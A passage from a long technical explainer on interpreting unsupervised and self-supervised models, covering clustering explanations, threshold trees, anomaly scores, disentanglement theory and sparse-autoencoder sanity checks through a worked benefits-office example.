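| Both columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

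Rescaling, the usual remedy, produces a tie here, so the starting points decide the outcome. Rescaling is also a choice, because it gives the full range of months in the file the same weight as the full range of savings. If one claimant with 50,000 euros joined the file, the rescaled gap in savings between A and B would shrink from 1 to about 0.04, and months would dominate again.

Both groupings are easy to explain. One cut describes each of them perfectly: months above 15 when savings are in thousands, and savings above 2,000 euros when they are in hundreds. These cuts are also exact accounts of how k-means treats new claims. With centres at (10, 2) and (20, 2), the savings terms cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other, and what remains is

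(months − 10)² − (months − 20)² = 20 × months − 300,

which is positive whenever months exceed 15. Claim E, with 18 months and savings of 3,000 euros, has a squared distance of 65 to one centre and 5 to the other, and months account for the whole difference of 60. "Months above 12" would describe the four original claims equally well, but it would be false about the model, which puts a claim with 14 months in the other group.

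So the office can explain a k-means group as completely as it can explain a logistic regression. But it can't tell from the four rows alone whether to group by months or by savings. Grouping by savings would better match the inspectors' verdicts, since B and D were the overpaid claims, while an office planning help for long-term claimants would want to group by months. The supervised nearest-neighbour result also changed when savings were measured in hundreds instead of thousands, but an office with labels can try both units and keep the one that better predicts labels it has held back.

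### No method has every desirable property

A cleverer algorithm might be expected to find the right grouping by itself. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gives a reason for doubt. He treats a clustering method as a function that receives the distances between cases and returns groups, and proves that no such function can satisfy three simple conditions together:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
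- **Richness.** Every possible division of the cases into groups is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If cases in the same group move closer together and cases in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Single linkage illustrates the conflict. This method starts with every case in its own group and keeps joining the two nearest groups until it reaches a stopping point the developer has chosen. If it stops at two groups, it can never return three, so it lacks richness. If it stops once the nearest groups are more than 5 units apart, switching from kilometres to metres changes the result, so it lacks scale invariance. If it stops once that gap exceeds half the largest distance in the data, moving a remote group further away raises the limit and may merge two other groups that used to be separate, which violates consistency.

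The grouping at the benefits office flips because recording savings in hundreds changes the relative distances. The distance from A to B goes from 2 to 20, while the distance from A to C stays at 10. This isn't a failure of scale invariance, which concerns multiplying every distance by the same factor. If the office multiplies both columns by ten, the two sums of squares become 400 and 10,000, and k-means still chooses {A, B} and {C, D}. A method that satisfied Kleinberg's scale invariance could still flip when only the savings column is rescaled. His theorem takes the distances as given, but the office has to decide how many euros count as much as a month before it can calculate them.

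The theorem also allows for useful clustering. K-means with a fixed number of groups lacks richness, but that doesn't matter to an office that has two teams of inspectors and wants two groups. Later researchers weakened the conditions enough for some methods to meet all of them, including k-means when the data falls into clearly separate groups. The theorem rules out a general-purpose method that meets all three original conditions on every dataset, so a developer who says that "the algorithm found the groups" should also be able to say which of those conditions the method doesn't meet.

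### Describing groups by thresholds

Four claims with two features are an easy case. Makarychev and Shan (2021) observe in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* that a k-means group has a simple mathematical description, but people may still find it hard to use. To place one case, a person must calculate its distance to every centre using every feature. With ten groups and twenty features, that means 200 squared differences. Everyday categories are simpler. A skyscraper is a building at least 100 or 150 metres tall, depending on the source, and a very-low-calorie diet allows 800 kilocalories a day or less.

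Dasgupta and colleagues proposed describing clusters in the same way, with what they call a threshold tree. Each branching point in the tree tests one feature against one number, and each end point, or leaf, is a cluster. A tree with k leaves uses at most k − 1 tests, however many features the data has. Their algorithm builds one from an existing k-means result:

1. Put all the cases and all the k centres at the top of the tree.
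2. Look at every cut on a single feature that separates at least two centres.
3. Choose the cut with the fewest mistakes, where a mistake is a case that lands on the opposite side from its own centre.
4. Repeat on each side until every leaf contains exactly one centre.

For six new claims, the office records years on benefit and savings in thousands of euros: (1, 1), (1, 4), (4, 1), (3, 6), (6, 3) and (6, 6). K-means puts the first three in one group and the last three in another, with centres at (2, 2) and (5, 5). The squared distances from the claims to their centres add up to 24. No single cut on years or savings reproduces these groups. One of the best, "more than two years on benefit", makes one mistake by moving the claimant with four years and 1,000 euros into the second group. With the centres recalculated, the total rises to 29.25, or 1.22 times the original.

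The office must decide whether to assign claims with the tree or keep the k-means groups. If it uses the tree, the claimant with four years on benefit belongs to the second group, and the explanation is exact. If it keeps the k-means groups but copies the tree's rule into its letters, her letter is false. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations of supervised models applies unchanged here. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) classes threshold trees as explainable by design because the tree replaces the original clustering.

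A tree can avoid the mistake by testing a weighted sum of columns. Argov and Wagner mention earlier work on trees of this kind, which can reproduce any k-means grouping exactly, but add that they are arguably less explainable. For the six claims, the exact k-means rule is "years plus savings above 7", which is easy to follow. A weighted sum of thirty columns would be no easier to understand than the original grouping.

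### What a simple description costs

Dasgupta and colleagues define the "price of explainability" as the cost of the best threshold tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. For the six claims it is 1.22. Theorists have mostly studied its worst-case value.

For k-medians the answer is nearly settled. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that the price is at most

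1 + H(k − 1), where H(k − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1).

This bound is 2 for two groups, about 3.08 for five and about 6.18 for a hundred. A random procedure achieves it on average. The procedure takes the centres of an existing clustering and keeps making random cuts that separate some of them, until each centre is alone. Gupta and colleagues also construct datasets on which no threshold tree gets below about ln k times the optimum, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since H(k − 1) grows like ln k, no other procedure can have a much better guarantee when there are many groups.

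For k-means the increase over the optimum can be far larger, because distances are squared and a case assigned to a distant centre adds much more to the total. Gupta and colleagues put the worst-case ratio to the optimum between order k and order k ln ln k, where k is the number of groups. "Order" leaves out a constant factor, so these results give no definite figure for five groups. For two groups, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that there is always a single cut that keeps the total to at most 4 times the optimum for k-means, or 2 times for k-medians.

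Theorists construct these worst cases deliberately. In Gupta and colleagues' construction, one centre is surrounded by a ring of cases, one along each feature. The other centres are placed so that every cut separating them from the first centre also separates a case in the ring from that centre and assigns it to a distant group. Real data are rarely arranged this way. They also often have fewer useful features, and *Near-Optimal Explainable k-Means for All Dimensions* (Charikar and Hu, 2021) shows that this helps. With two features, requiring the clustering to be explainable multiplies the k-means error by a factor of at most order log k × log log k. The worst-case factor approaches order k only when there are many features.

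The price of explainability also depends on the objective. *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (2021), by Laber and Murtinho, covers k-centres, a method that minimizes the largest distance between any case and its centre. With two features, the price for k-centres grows like the square root of k, because a single badly placed case is enough to ruin the result.

Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, assume that cases scatter at random around the centres of their groups, rather than analysing the worst case. The price of explainability then depends on how far the tree's mistakes move cases from their own centres, compared with the ordinary scatter within groups. If few cases fall on the wrong side of a cut, the ratio stays close to 1.

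The worst case was unusual in experiments. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) found that threshold trees with one leaf per group had 5–30% more squared error than ordinary k-means. When several leaves could belong to the same group, trees with two to four times as many leaves as groups came within 1–2% of k-means on eleven datasets. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Frost and colleagues suspect that no tree of this kind can work there, because single pixels describe a picture too poorly. For the six claims, one more leaf is enough. The tree matches k-means exactly if the second group requires both more than two years on benefit and more than 2,000 euros.

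### Where thresholds stop working

A tree with a low cost can still move some cases to a different group, and the person whose claim moves may care more about that than about an average. Argov and Wagner measured the agreement between groupings directly with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The trees below all try to reproduce a k-means grouping with one leaf per group.

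| Data | Features | Tree method designed for k-means | SpEx | Ordinary decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measurements of dry beans | 16 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Photographs in 101 categories | 512 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Newsgroup posts | 768 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, the features are measurements that a specialist can name. In the other three, a neural network has turned each picture or text into a list of several hundred numbers, and k-means has grouped the lists. A tree that tests one number at a time reproduces these groups poorly, and even a perfect tree would be of little use because a reader can't interpret "number 212 is above 0.03". All five rows use k-means and no labels, so neither can explain why the trees do worse in the last three. The drop occurs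 where the features come from a network, although the number of groups also differs between datasets and probably contributes.

The last column describes what many developers would try first, which is to treat the cluster numbers as labels and train a standard supervised decision tree to predict them. Dasgupta and colleagues show with an artificial dataset how this can fail. Five hundred cases lie near (−2, 0), five hundred lie near (2, 0), and two outliers sit far above them at (−2, v) and (2, v). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. A standard tree first separates the large groups, since that sorts the most cases, but the same split also separates the outliers from each other. With three leaves, one outlier must then share a leaf with a large group. The tree assigns 1,001 of the 1,002 cases correctly, yet its k-means cost grows without limit as v increases.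 That cost depends on how far the misplaced case lies from the group it was put in, which a count of correct labels ignores.

Argov and Wagner's own method, SpEx, works for groupings that have no centres, such as two interlocking crescents, which k-means cannot separate but other clustering methods can. SpEx links every pair of cases in the same group and looks for cuts that break few of these links, relative to the number on each side. On the larger datasets, it reproduced such groupings much better than ordinary trees did, but its agreement with them was still only 0.19 for newsgroup posts and 0.28 for handwritten digits. Argov and Wagner acknowledge that on k-means groupings SpEx has no advantage over the method designed for them.

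### Borderline cases and outside descriptions

K-means assigns every case to a single group, even where the data doesn't support the choice. A claim with 15 months on benefit and savings of 2,000 euros lies exactly halfway between the centres (10, 2) and (20, 2), but k-means still puts it in one of the two groups. In *Explainable Evidential Clustering*, Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025) start from a kind of clustering that can assign such a case to "group 1 or 2", because it distributes confidence over sets of groups as well as single groups. Their method then builds a threshold tree in which a leaf can also stand for more than one group.

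The difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. If a claim clearly belongs to group 1, the answer "group 1 or 2" is vague but true, while "group 2" is wrong. Lopes de Souza and colleagues let the person who will use the result grade such vague answers from 0 (as bad as the wrong answer) to 1 (as good as the right one). The algorithm minimizes the total dissatisfaction. They report explanations that were "satisfactory up to 93% of the time", taking the user's preferences into account. That is the best figure, and a user with less patience for vague answers would have graded the same tree lower. The approach is still attractive for a benefits office, because a caseworker can learn that a claim is borderline before she writes to the claimant.

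Other methods describe a group with information that the clustering algorithm never used. Downey and Ravi (2025), in *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information*, attach tags to each case and look for a short list of tags that covers the whole group. A group of photographs might get the description "every picture shows a baby, a bicycle or a dog". A quick procedure picks the tag that covers the most cases, then the tag that covers the most of the remaining cases, and so on. It can miss the shortest list, so Downey and Ravi also use a slower, exact procedure. In a collection of films, one or two tags sometimes covered a whole group but gave little information about it. Downey and Ravi therefore search for a second list that shares no tags with the first, and require every case to match both.

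Describing a group by its tags is a good way to make it recognizable when its features are unreadable, but it doesn't explain the same thing as a threshold tree. K-means did not use tags such as "baby" or "bicycle", so they cannot be the reason for the grouping. Downey and Ravi's definition also doesn't require the tags to be rare in other groups. If the office reports that everyone in group 2 is self-employed or has moved house recently, that may be equally true of group 1. A caseworker should ask for the same figure for the other groups before she draws any conclusion from the description. How well people understand such descriptions has to be tested in user studies.

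### What an anomaly score measures

An alarm usually starts as an anomaly score that has passed a limit somebody chose. Suppose claim F arrives, with 30 months on benefit and savings of 2,000 euros. A simple anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest claim on file. With savings in thousands, C and D are equally near, at

10² + 1² = 101.

Each of the four old claims scores 4, so F scores about 25 times as much. With savings measured in hundreds, F scores 10² + 10² = 200, and the old claims score 100 each. An office that raised an alarm at ten times the usual score would flag F in the first case but not the second.

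The score also depends on who else is in the file. Adding another claimant with 31 months and 2,000 euros lowers F's score from 101 to 1, although nothing about F has changed. For the same reason, a fraudster who submits fifty nearly identical false claims can make all of them look normal. An alarm shows that a claim is rare, but the office needs some other reason to connect rarity with overpayment, since F's long spell on benefit may simply reflect a long illness.

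A popular alternative avoids the problem of units. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It makes random cuts in the data until each case is alone, and relies on the idea that an unusual case will be alone sooner. To make a cut, the algorithm picks a feature at random and then a threshold at random between the lowest and highest values that remain. It repeats the process to build many trees and computes

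score(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

- h(x) is the number of cuts needed to isolate case x in one tree, and E[h(x)] is its average over the trees.
- n is the number of cases used to build each tree.
- H(n − 1) is the same sum of fractions as in the price of explainability.
- c(n) is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a random search tree with n entries, which allows for the fact that larger samples need more cuts.

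A case that needs exactly c(n) cuts on average scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 for cases that need very few. With five claims on file, c(5) is about 2.57. Half of the trees begin with a cut on months, and half of those cuts fall between 20 and 30, so a quarter of the trees isolate F at once. Working through all the possibilities gives these averages:

| Claim | Average number of cuts | Score |
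|---|---|---|
| F | 2.00 | 0.58 |
| A and B | 2.44 | 0.52 |
| C and D | 2.69 | 0.48 |

The differences are small because there are only five claims. Recording savings in hundreds would change none of these numbers, since the algorithm chooses each threshold within the feature's range, whatever the unit. Supervised decision trees share this advantage, while the results of nearest-neighbour methods depend on units with or without labels. In these examples, sensitivity to units therefore depends on the type of model and not on whether it uses labels.

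A person can follow any single tree in the forest, but the standard version grows 100 of them, each from 256 cases drawn at random, and bases the score on their average. Nobody reads 100 random trees to find out why one claim set off an alarm, so the office needs an attribution, as it would for a supervised random forest.

### Dividing an alarm among the features

The nearest-neighbour score is a sum with one term per feature, but each feature's share of the total depends on the units used. With savings in thousands, months on benefit contribute 100 of F's score of 101, so a caseworker would conclude that F stands out almost entirely because of time on benefit. With savings in hundreds, months contribute 100 of 200, and savings would appear to contribute equally.

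The second reading is strange, because F's savings of 2,000 euros equal the average savings in the four old claims. It attributes half of the alarm to savings only because F's nearest neighbours have savings of 1,000 and 3,000 euros. If the office measured distance from the average claim instead, savings would contribute nothing, whatever the unit. For the isolation forest, one rough attribution is to count how often the cut that isolates F is made on each feature.

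| Score | Share of F's alarm due to months |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average claim | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour, savings in thousands | 99% |
| Isolation forest, final cut | 62.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, savings in hundreds | 50% |

Each of these figures is correct for its own score, and the scores are based on different definitions of "unusual." The attribution of claim D's 62% also changed with the claim chosen for comparison, but every comparison concerned the same prediction about overpayment. For F's alarm, the office also chose what the score measures. An explanation of the alarm should therefore state the definition of "unusual" and the comparison before giving any percentages.

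General attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME need no labels either, and can explain an anomaly score as easily as a probability. They have the same weaknesses here, and their use of invented cases may do more harm than it does with a supervised model. An invented claim that combines F's months with another claimant's savings can be more unusual than either real claim, and the method then explains F's score partly by the score the detector gives a claim that nobody submitted.

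A counterfactual is again easier to check. With savings in thousands and an alarm at ten times the usual score, the limit is 40. F would fall below it if the claimant had spent 26 months on benefit instead of 30, since 6² + 1² = 37. The caseworker then knows which entry to verify first, but not whether it is suspicious or whether the detector is reacting to something irrelevant in how the data was collected. Answering that last question requires testing the detector.

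### Groups and alarms computed by a neural network

Many recent systems compress the data with a neural network before they look for groups. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl, 2025) reviews these methods for time series such as heart rates, sensor readings and share prices, and sorts the explanations by the stage of the process at which they are introduced.

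Some methods first make the input readable. They search for shapelets, short characteristic stretches of a curve, and describe each record by how closely it matches them. A reader can then see which shapes the records in a group contain and which they lack. Other methods constrain the network. For example, one system for intensive care arranges patients' states on a two-dimensional map, with similar states next to each other, so that a doctor can follow a patient moving from a stable region towards a critical one. A third approach forms the groups first, then trains a decision tree to predict each record's group from features that people understand, such as average heart rate.

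In one study that Schlegel and colleagues describe, researchers used a network and k-means to sort brain recordings from people with schizophrenia into eight states, and found that the states differed in the strength of slow delta waves. A neurologist can use that description, but it doesn't establish that the network relied on delta waves, because something else that varies with them could have driven the grouping. Schlegel and colleagues give similar warnings about trees fitted afterwards, which only approximate the network, and about attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks. They conclude that developers still mostly treat interpretability as an add-on, and call for measures of faithfulness designed for unsupervised systems.

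The same problem arises with alarms from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds it approximately from them. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt case. Some of the video detectors that Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues reviewed work this way. Because the score is a sum over features or pixels, developers can show which ones contributed most and offer that as the explanation.

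Planting a known error tests whether such an explanation points to the right feature. Suppose that in every cleared claim, savings in thousands of euros equal the number of years on benefit. A minimal autoencoder, which compresses each claim to one number and can fit only straight lines, learns this line and rebuilds any claim as the nearest point on it. A clerk then enters 5 years instead of 1 for a claimant with savings of 1,000 euros. The system rebuilds (5, 1) as (3, 3), and the score is 2² + 2² = 8. Half of the score comes from each feature, so the explanation attributes the error equally to savings and years, although only the years are wrong.

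Changing savings to 5,000 euros would remove the alarm just as well as changing years to 1. The explanation cannot identify the wrong entry because the system has learned only how the two numbers go together. The caseworker has to open the file to find it.

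## Explaining large models trained to predict their own data

Suppose the benefits office buys a language model to summarize its files, and the summary of claim D ends with "The claimant was probably overpaid." Anyone can understand that sentence, unlike "group 2", but the caseworker can't tell what produced it. The model has billions of parameters. It learned from several training signals one after another, so it is neither purely supervised nor purely unsupervised.

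### From next-word prediction to a chat system

The first and longest stage is self-supervised training on next words. The model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one), and the penalty is

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next word).

If a file note begins "She did not declare her" and the next word is "savings", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 50%, and 0.22 if it gave it 80%. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

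After this stage, a developer can describe the texts the model learned from and say what its probabilities mean. If the model gives "overpaid" a probability of 70% after the words "Claim D was", it is estimating how a text like this would continue. The office's logistic regression learned from verdicts on actual claims, so the 62% it gave claim D is an estimate about the claim itself.

A model with no further training only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it to predict example replies, many written by people, word by word. The loss function is the same, but the replies are now labels in the ordinary sense, since somebody chose them as the right answers.

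Developers then usually add rewards. In one common method, raters compare two replies to the same request, and a second model learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two replies score 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 73%. This comes from applying the logistic regression formula to the difference between the scores, with the raters' choices as labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies with high scores. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests.

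| Stage | Training signal | What a developer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | The word that came next | Which texts the model learned from |
| Example replies | Replies chosen as good answers | Who chose them, and by what instructions |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards from ratings or checked answers | What earned a reward, and who decided |

These reports can matter to a claimant. A rater's choice is a proxy label for truth, because it records which reply the rater liked. If raters tended to prefer replies that reach a conclusion, the words "probably overpaid" may reflect that preference more than anything in the file. But even a complete account of all three stages would not explain what the parameters compute or why the model wrote this sentence about this claim.

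### Why unlabelled data does not settle what a representation means

To answer those questions, researchers study the model's representation, the list of numbers it uses internally to encode an input. This list would be easier to explain if each number stood for one thing a person could name. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this.

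Methods for learning disentangled representations assume that a few independent factors generate the data. For a picture, the factors might be the position, size and colour of an object. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one of its numbers. For any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, a theorem shows that there are infinitely many reversible ways to convert them into new factors that have exactly the same distribution but are completely mixed, so that changing any one old factor changes all the new ones. Both sets of factors can generate the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which set is real, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other.

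Rotation shows why. Suppose the office's files depend on two independent factors, time on benefit (u) and savings (v), both measured in standard deviations from the average and both following the normal bell curve. Now define

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

A claimant with u = 1 and v = 1 has a = 1.41 and b = 0. If her savings fall to the average, v becomes 0, and a and b both become 0.71. So a and b each mix time with savings. Yet across all claimants, a and b are independent and follow the same bell curve, just as u and v do, because the cloud of points is round and looks the same after a 45-degree turn. A network that encodes a and b can rebuild every file as well as one that encodes u and v.

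The result also holds for factors that don't follow bell curves. If the factors are spread evenly over a square, rotating the square would move its corners, but one can first stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with infinite data. It adds that real data may have structure that favours the true factors, and that a particular kind of model may happen to settle on them. The theorem only rules out a method that works for arbitrary data without such help. Kleinberg's theorem about clustering has a similar implication, since in both cases a person has to supply an assumption that the data do not contain.

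Locatello and colleagues then tested whether existing methods benefit from such luck. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. The models were variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders that add a little noise to the compressed numbers. The study covered six methods for disentangling those numbers, each with six settings and 50 random seeds, which fix the random numbers used at the start of training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

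Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its images, did not reliably identify the good runs, so a developer could not depend on them to choose one. Locatello and colleagues also used one dataset's labels to choose settings, then applied those settings to another dataset. Judged by the same measure of disentanglement, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. The images were toy-like and the networks small by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, though the theorem doesn't depend on model size.

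### What training with labels guarantees

A corresponding result holds for models trained with labels. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary classifier recovers the true factors up to a linear map, so each number in its representation is a weighted sum of the factors.

They assume that every class has a typical point on a sphere, that individual cases scatter symmetrically around the point for their class, and that no two sets of factors produce the same input. They also require enough classes, sufficiently spread out, and a network that reaches the lowest possible value of its loss, −ln(probability given to the correct class). Next-word training uses the same loss, with words as the classes, but we should not expect text to scatter symmetrically around points on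 a sphere.

The two theorems do not show that labels make a representation meaningful. In the example above, a and b are weighted sums of time and savings, so a classifier that stored a and b would satisfy the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues. Its representation would contain both factors, but neither number would stand for time or savings alone. Someone would still need examples labelled by savings to find the combination that recovers savings, (a − b)/√2.

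The labels also do not have to come from people. Reizinger and colleagues first prove their result for a self-supervised method that gives every training example its own number and trains the network to predict that number, including from altered copies of the example. They then derive the supervised theorem by replacing the example numbers with class labels, and conclude that almost any classification task is enough. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the structure of the data, which Locatello and colleagues deliberately left out.

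In simulations that matched the assumptions, classifiers recovered five factors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. R² fell to 0.82 with 20 factors, and to 0.66 when cases clustered very tightly around their class points. On images of simple three-dimensional scenes, Reizinger and colleagues trained networks only to name the object's shape, then tried to predict its size. Predictions from the raw pixels had a correlation of 0.21 with the true size, compared with 0.99 for predictions from the inside of an image network. On real photographs, they could predict many properties that human annotators had recorded, though they could also predict some of these, such as whether a picture was darker than usual, from an untrained network. They acknowledge that these properties are probably not the true factors behind the photographs.

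### Two ways of reading a representation

A probe tests for a concept that someone has already named. To find out whether the office's language model encodes "this letter mentions savings", a researcher labels a set of letters, runs the model on them, and records its activations, the numbers at some layer inside the network. She then trains a logistic regression to predict the labels from the activations.

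If the probe does well on new letters, the layer contains the information. To test whether the model also uses it, she can alter the activations in proportion to the probe's weights and see how the output changes.

A sparse autoencoder starts without labels or names. It tries to write each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

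Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and each z is the strength with which the feature is active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, averaged over the data, as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes having many features active. Suppose a layer has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two at strengths 3 and 4 rebuilds x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Using only the third at strength 5 also rebuilds x exactly but gives a lower loss, because the penalty is only 5λ.

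By design, the dictionary in this example has more directions than the layer has units. Single units in a language model often respond to unrelated things, such as legal text and DNA sequences. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network encodes more concepts than it has units by representing them with overlapping directions. For one language model, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 features, 32 times the number of units in the layer.

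People name each feature afterwards. They look at the passages in which it is most active and describe what those passages have in common, or have another language model write the description. The caseworker had to do the same work for "group 2", but here it is repeated tens of thousands of times. The developer also chooses λ and the size of the dictionary, as she chose the number of clusters in k-means.

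A probe's meaning is clear from the start, but it finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find a concept nobody had in mind, though someone then has to confirm that the name given to it is accurate.

### Comparing probes with sparse autoencoders

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with a model's raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a front-page headline or an address in Manhattan. For each task, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They also applied five ordinary methods directly to the raw activations. Both approaches used labels for the task, so the comparison tested whether features found without labels are a better starting point than the raw activations.

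When Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, they selected sparse features in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than when they left those features out. They then made the tasks harder by using very few examples, making one answer rare, mislabeling some examples, or testing on a different kind of text. Sparse features brought no overall improvement in any of these conditions.

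Sparse features did make the probes easier to inspect. The researchers trained one probe to detect the phrase "living room" and tested it on text in a different language. One of its eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, and another to objects and materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by relevance, using only their descriptions, and the top feature alone did slightly better on the new text than all eight together. Nobody could make that kind of correction by looking at 3,000 unnamed weights. The researchers also used sparse features to find faults in the datasets, but found that simpler methods could do the same.

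The trade-off is starker in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which examines a network that encodes each neutrino event in 256 numbers. A probe trained on labels predicted the error in the estimated direction with an area under the curve of 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing. No single sparse feature passed the researchers' tests for the same quantity. They had expected the probe to do better, since it can combine all 256 numbers to predict one target, while a feature is learned without the target and has to capture it alone. So if a search through a feature dictionary finds nothing about savings, the office can't conclude that the model ignores savings.

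### Tests on random networks and repeated training

A feature with a convincing name may still describe the text rather than the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing a network's parameters with random numbers, as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomized copies of those models. They then had a language model describe each feature, and scored each description by how well it helped that model recognize the words that activated the feature.

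In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared. A random network still processes the same word the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "the word *savings*" even in an untrained model.

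However, later layers of the trained networks had features that responded to many different words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that features from trained models are worthless. They recommend measuring how abstract the features are and always including a random network for comparison.

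Korznikov and colleagues randomized the sparse autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, in another they let the directions move only a little from a random start, and in a third they fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. They then compared these versions with normally trained ones on four common measures. The best-known results are:

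| Measure | Normal training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, so a supplier who quotes a description score of 0.90 has given the office very little evidence that the features are real. But each version froze or restrained only one half of the autoencoder and left the other half free to adapt, so the results don't show that learned features are arbitrary.

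Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so they could count how many a sparse autoencoder found. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common. This method is most likely to miss explanations that depend on a rare concept, such as an unusual exemption in benefits law.

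Training a sparse autoencoder more than once gives another check on its features, because those that belong to the model should appear each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the set of features an autoencoder learns as a useful way to break up the model's activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

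Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction close enough to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% because the language models and dictionary sizes were different. The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

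Removing the stable features damaged the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words, while the stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling whether a feature was stable or unstable when given only its description.

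Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features' directions varied from run to run but together covered much the same region of the space of activations, so the features were not simply noise. Turning u and v into a and b likewise changes the axes within the plane but not the plane itself. Unlabelled data can show that the region matters without determining which directions in it should be named. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting features from several runs and building a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. The new dictionary rebuilt the activations about as well as a normal one.

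Another approach is to replace the autoencoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a method called ConSDL, whose features agree better between runs. On image tasks and on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, its best one or five features predicted the answers about as well as those of the strongest sparse autoencoders. Greater consistency helps a reviewer who wants to repeat an analysis, but two runs can agree on a feature that the model never uses.

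### Searching for what a model knows

A caseworker who reads "probably overpaid" might want to know whether the model internally represents that statement as true. A supervised probe for truth needs statements that people have labelled true or false, so it can't go beyond what the labellers know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed a method that doesn't need these labels, called contrast-consistent search.

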